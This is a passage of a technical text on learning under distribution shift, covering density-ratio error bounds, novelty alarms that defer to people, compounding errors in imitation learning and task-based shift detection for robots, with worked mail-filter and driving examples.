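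Requiring the averages to match exactly would be too strict. Suppose source inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and h returns 1 for inputs of 0 or more. Then h labels half of the source inputs 1, and all of the target inputs. A learner that abstains on few source inputs can't remove this difference, and it doesn't need to, since no input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source.

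A PQ learner can also be turned into a TDS learner that accepts if the PQ learner abstains on few target inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove the converse for learners that assume nothing about the source distribution. If a TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer everywhere. If it rejects a target sample of m inputs, they replace the inputs of a source sample with target inputs one at a time. The probability of rejection rises from near 0 to near 1, so at least one replacement raises it by about 1/m. The TDS learner can therefore be used to tell, slightly better than by guessing, whether a single input came from the source or the target.

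Klivans and colleagues use this weak signal to divide the input space into regions and run the TDS learner again within them. Each final region is one that the learner accepts, one with almost only target inputs, or one with almost only source inputs. The combined classifier abstains only where almost all inputs come from the target. It can give any answer where almost all inputs come from the source, because few target inputs fall there.

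Because of this equivalence, the hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. An efficient TDS learner for linear classifiers that made no assumptions about the source distribution would also solve the open problem about DNF formulas. Klivans and colleagues show that this obstacle disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target. A mail provider using this approach would need someone to label messages that the algorithm made up.

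## What the bounds imply for novelty alarms

Some systems pass an input to a person when it looks unlike the training data. A mail filter of this kind computes a novelty score for each message, classifies the message if the score is below a cut-off, and otherwise leaves the decision to the user.

The bounds do not apply directly to a novelty alarm that checks one message at a time. They limit a classifier's average error over a whole target domain, and the divergence compares two distributions, so it is not defined for a single message. The density ratio connects the bounds to the alarm because it has a value for each input and also relates the error rates of the two domains.

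### From the density ratio to an alarm

We call an input familiar if it is at most c times as probable in the target as in the source, and novel otherwise. Inputs that never occur in the source are therefore always novel. We assume covariate shift and write u for the share of target inputs that are novel.

1. The target error is the share of target inputs that are familiar and misclassified, plus the share that are novel and misclassified.
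2. The classifier is wrong about the same inputs in both domains, and familiar inputs are at most c times as probable in the target. The familiar part is therefore at most c · ε_S.
3. The novel part is at most u, even if the classifier gets every novel input wrong.

Together these give

ε_T(h) ≤ c · ε_S(h) + u

With c = 3, a source error of 0.02 and 15% novel inputs, the error bound is 3 × 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.21. If the system defers to a person on every novel input and the person answers correctly, only the first term remains, so errors affect at most 6% of all inputs, or about 7% of those the model answers.

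The choice of c sets the balance between deferrals and errors. Suppose the two domains contain these kinds of mail:

| Kind of mail | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Receipts | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Newsletters | 15% | 45% | 3 |
| Invitations | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Messages in a new language | 0 | 5% | Infinite |

A source error of 0.02 then leads to the following guarantees:

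| Cut-off c | Share deferred | Errors left after deferring | Errors without deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | At most 2% | At most 62% |
| 3 | 15% | At most 6% | At most 21% |
| 10 | 5% | At most 20% | At most 25% |

These results assume covariate shift. Suppose the new users also disagree with the source labels on familiar messages that make up 5% of their mail. The filter could be wrong about all of these, so for c = 3 both limits rise by 0.05, to 0.26 without deferral and 0.11 with it. The alarm doesn't flag these messages, because it scores the input and only the correct label has changed.

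Many novelty scores also don't measure the density ratio. A score based only on the training data can show that an input is rare in the source, but not how common it is in the target. If newsletters make up 5% of the training mail and all of a new inbox, their density ratio is 20, but no single newsletter looks unusual. If a kind of message makes up one in 10,000 messages in both mailboxes, its ratio is 1, but an alarm for rare inputs would flag it. The guarantee above covers only alarms that flag every input with a ratio above c.

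### A recent lemma with the same two parts

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a result of the same form, but its added term accounts for changed labels. In *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, they study language models that receive labelled examples in the prompt. A search program picks examples from a database (the source) that resemble the query (from the target).

Their lemma concerns excess error, which here means how far a classifier's error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve. It uses the relative strength of the source's signal, which is how clearly the source favours a label compared with the target. If 60% of source users and 90% of target users call a message spam, the margins over one half are 0.1 and 0.4, so the relative strength is one quarter. If the two domains favour opposite labels, it is 0.

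Let v be the share of target inputs whose relative strength is below some level κ, and let W be the largest density ratio. Then

excess target error ≤ v + (W/κ) · excess source error

The proof splits the inputs much as before. Where the relative strength is at least κ, both domains favour the same label, so a wrong choice in the target is also wrong in the source. In the example, calling the message legitimate raises the expected error on it by 0.2 in the source (from 0.4 to 0.6) and by 0.8 in the target (from 0.1 to 0.9), which is 1/κ = 4 times as much. Changing the input distribution multiplies the total by at most W. The remaining inputs add at most their share, v.

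The lemma requires a finite density ratio everywhere, so it has no term for inputs that never occur in the source. Its v corresponds to the 5% of familiar messages with changed labels, not to the 15% that are novel. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from source data can guarantee an excess error below v/2.

One experiment used sentences whose positive or negative tone several people had rated, with about 40% disagreement. Each of 878 raters served as a separate target. When the database held only the target rater's own earlier ratings, retrieving similar sentences worked much better than drawing that rater's sentences at random. As other people's ratings made up more of the database, the error rose until random examples from the target rater worked better than similar ones from everybody. A larger model did not remove the problem. Retrieval picks the closest sentences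 available, so a novelty score that measures distance to the examples would tend to be low in just the cases where the examples' labels mislead the model.

### What the alarm rate does not show

If 15% of inputs are novel, the model might be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. The table gives the share of inputs in each group for both cases, assuming the model is wrong about 6% of familiar inputs.

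| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** (system defers) | 15% or 0 | 0 or 15% |
| **Familiar** (system answers) | 79% in both cases | 6% in both cases |

The alarm rate is 15% in both cases. Without deferral, the model's error would be 6% in one case and 21% in the other, so deferring prevents either no errors or errors on 15% of inputs. The alarm limits the worst-case error, and the developer can measure in advance, on unlabelled inputs, how often it will trigger, but it does not estimate how competent the model is. The constructions with matching and flipped labels showed the same thing for whole domains.

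People's answers on deferred inputs are target labels, so they can show which case holds. By the earlier calculation, about 738 of them are enough to estimate the model's error on novel inputs to within 5 percentage points. At a deferral rate of 15%, collecting that many takes about 4,900 messages. These labels cover only novel inputs, so a developer who wants to detect changed labels on familiar inputs has to send people a random sample of those too.

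In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) use the same four groups to criticize novelty detection. They call the set of inputs a model gets right its scope, and argue that developers should judge an alarm by how well it flags inputs outside the scope, whether or not those inputs are novel. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on landing aircraft by camera, adopts this distinction between out-of-scope and novel inputs and describes novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

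Guérin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that classifies small photographs. It is right about 93.7% of the original test images, and its accuracy falls as they make the images brighter. Suppose half of the inputs are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect novelty alarm flags exactly the brightened half. Their accuracy figures then imply the following:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Alarms on images the network gets wrong | Share of all errors that the alarm catches |
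|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 91% |

At a factor of 2, four out of five alarms are needless, and the alarm still misses about a quarter of the errors because the network makes them on ordinary images. A better novelty detector would not change these figures, since this one already separates the two halves perfectly.

In a larger experiment, Guérin and colleagues tested six kinds of alarm with two network designs and 27 sets of novel images, which included unknown categories, corrupted pictures and deliberate attacks. They found that very good scores for detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking the alarms by those scores did not identify the one that best detected errors. They also improved the alarms by removing the training images that the network misclassified before fitting, because an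 alarm fitted to those images learns to treat similar inputs as safe.

### The case for deferring on novel inputs

The main argument for a novelty alarm is that the source labels may not determine the correct labels for novel inputs, as in the impossibility theorem on divergence. A system that defers on novel inputs needs no assumption about their labels, because the model makes no predictions on them.

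The alarm also needs no target labels, so a developer can install it before anyone has checked any target inputs. And in some applications, novelty does imply error. Guérin and colleagues give the example of showing a frog to a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog". Either answer is wrong, so an alarm on such a picture is always warranted.

Deferring is worthwhile if the errors it prevents outweigh the human checks it requires. Suppose one error is as bad as ten human checks. Deferring on 15% of inputs is then as bad as making errors on 1.5% of them, and it prevents errors on between 0 and 15%. A developer guarding against the worst case would defer, but one who wants the best average result should defer only if the model would get more than a tenth of the novel inputs wrong. The developer can't tell from the novelty score whether it would.

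### The case against treating novelty as incompetence

Needless deferrals can make a useful model unavailable. They are especially likely when the alarm examines many features that have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose each of n independent yes-or-no features is "yes" for 50% of source inputs and 55% of target inputs. As noted earlier, small differences like these multiply into large density ratios:

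| Number of features n | Target inputs with a density ratio above 3 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

If the correct label and the model's answer both depend on only one of these features, the largest relevant ratio is 1.1. If the source error is 0.02, the target error is then at most 0.022. An alarm that uses all 1,000 features and a cut-off of 3 would still defer on almost everything.

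Restricting the alarm to relevant features avoids this, but the developer has to know which features are relevant. If the developer leaves out a feature that affects the label, some inputs look familiar even though their correct answers have changed. Education was such a feature in the employment data from West Virginia and Maryland.

The ratio is also hard to estimate. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs estimates the probability q that an input came from the target, and q/(1 − q) estimates the density ratio. A cut-off of 3 corresponds to q = 0.75. For very unusual inputs, a small error in q causes a large error in the ratio, since q = 0.98 gives a ratio of 49 and q = 0.99 gives 99. This method also requires a sample of target inputs, which a developer may not have on the first day of use.

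Geometric definitions of familiarity also have a problem when the data have many features. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that even ordinary test images almost never lie in the convex hull of the training images, the set of all their weighted averages. By that standard, nearly every new image is novel, including those the model classifies correctly. Any practical alarm therefore needs someone to choose a cut-off, which determines how many correct answers the alarm blocks.

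Some methods in earlier sections avoid some needless deferrals by checking whether classifiers that fit the source data can disagree about an input, but they too can miss changed labels on familiar inputs.

### When a model's own actions change its inputs

Unlike in the cases so far, the target for a robot or a self-driving car depends on the model's answers, because each action affects what the system observes next. A **policy** is a rule that chooses an action from the current situation, or state. In imitation learning, a developer records an expert's actions and trains a policy to reproduce them. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary classification. The source then consists of the states the expert visits, and the target consists of the states the policy visits.

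Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can go. Let a run last K steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate on the states the expert visits. Then

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + K² · ε

Until the policy first differs from the expert, it visits the same states as the expert, so the probability that it makes any mistake during the run is at most K · ε. After a mistake, it may be in states the expert never visited and may go wrong on every remaining step, of which there are at most K. Multiplying the two gives the bound, K² · ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight in that the extra loss grows with the square of K on some problems.

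Suppose a driving policy makes a mistake in one in 1,000 of the states an expert driver visits, and a run has 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run. If the first mistake takes the car off course and every later action is wrong, the average is 4.9.

The split into familiar and novel inputs explains the difference. On-course states are no more common for the policy than for the expert, so c = 1 and the familiar part is at most 0.001. The car spends 4.79% of its steps off course, so u is 0.0479. The bound on the error rate is 0.0489, almost exactly the true value. Nearly all of the bound comes from novel states that the policy steered the car into.

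A novelty alarm is much more valuable here than in the mail example. If it hands control to a person at the first off-course state, and the person immediately returns the car to its course, the average falls back to about 0.1 mistakes per run, with about 0.1 handovers per run. If the policy could steer back by itself, the handovers would be unnecessary.

Harmful feedback can also involve inputs that look ordinary. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns that the previous action almost always predicts the current one. If it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it has just braked. Braking after braking is common in the expert's data too, so an alarm that looks for rare inputs could easily miss the problem.

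### How fast mistakes compound

Spencer and colleagues connect the growth of errors to the density ratio. Let W be the largest ratio between how often the policy and the expert visit any state. Let r be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ min( K · W · r · ε, K² · ε )

With K = 100, ε = 0.001 and r = 1, the limit is 0.1 · W or 10, whichever is smaller, so the density ratio W helps only if it is below 100. If the policy reaches states the expert never visits, W is infinite and only the quadratic limit of 10 remains. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, enough data can bring ε to zero and neither limit matters. Spencer and colleagues found that common benchmarks fall into this easy category and that plain behaviour cloning gave excellent results on them. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence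 about harder tasks.

One remedy is to collect labels for the states the policy visits. In Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger, the current policy acts and an expert then gives the right action for each state it visited. These answers are added to the training data, and the policy is trained again. The expert has to keep answering in every round, but after enough rounds the training data cover the states that the policy produces. If ε is now the error rate on those states, the extra loss is at most r · K · ε, which grows only in proportion to K when r does not grow with the length of the run.

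The extra cost can grow linearly with the length of a run even without such an expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, keep Ross and Bagnell's inequality but improve the estimate of how often a policy makes any mistake during a run. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the policy class contains the expert's policy, and that the same policy applies at every step. With n recorded runs, M policies to choose from and the standard log loss, the probability that the trained policy deviates at all during a run shrinks roughly as ln(M)/n, however long the run is. A run with any deviation adds at most K to the cost, so the extra cost grows as K · ln(M)/n. The older analysis gave K² · ln(M)/n, which is 100 times as much for a run of 100 steps.

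When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances fade by themselves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Like the impossibility theorems, their proof uses two cases that the learner cannot tell apart, in this case two physical systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the experts well enough destabilises one of the systems, and its small errors then grow at every step.

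In a simulation of such a system, random actions and no action both caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy. In a system like this, an alarm could switch the system to taking no action when no person is available.

The exponential result does not cover every kind of policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less when the policy committed to several actions at a time (action chunking), and they prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations also limit the growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a 2025 paper, studies both remedies and likewise reports that compounding appears milder when actions are discrete. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in every case.

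### Alarms based on task performance

An alarm can also respond to the results of the model's actions instead of how its inputs look. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents such an alarm for robots that can score each attempt from 0 (success) to 1 (failure).

1. Train a policy in a sample of environments and compute a PAC-Bayes upper limit on its average cost in the training distribution. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
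2. Run the policy in n new environments and record the average cost.
3. Raise the alarm if this average exceeds the limit by more than √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ).

The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. The system can use a similar comparison with a lower limit to declare that the new environments are no harder than the training ones. If neither comparison is conclusive, it reports "unknown".

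For a robot arm trained to pick up mugs, the limit on the average cost was 0.1 with δ = 0.01. With δ′ = 0.04, the formula raises the alarm after three failures in three attempts, or six in ten. When Farid and colleagues gave the real arm bowls instead of mugs, the method detected the change after three bowls.

Their drone experiments included cases from both problem groups in the two-by-two table. In one simulation, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the average cost, lowering it by 0.02. Two standard alarms based on the policy's output scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-based alarm flagged 0.1%. For the opposite case, they flew a real drone in wind from a fan. The policy's only input was a depth image, which does not show wind, so an alarm based only on the policy's output could not have detected the cause. The task-based alarm detected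 the strongest wind, about 5 metres per second, because the drone flew closer to obstacles.

The method can be slow to detect moderate harm. In ten real flights through narrower gaps, the average cost was about 0.29 above the limit, but the margin for ten flights is 0.40, so the alarm did not go off. At the same average cost, about 20 flights would have triggered it.

A more basic drawback is that the alarm can respond only after the system has performed badly. The system must also be able to measure its own failures. A drone can do this with a distance sensor, but a spam filter can detect a mistake only if the user reports it, and that report is in effect a target label. The alarm also applies to a group of environments, so it can't flag a single dangerous input in advance, as a novelty alarm might.

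Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, so the robot doesn't have to fail first. Predicting the cost from unlabelled inputs alone would again require an assumption linking those inputs to the cost.
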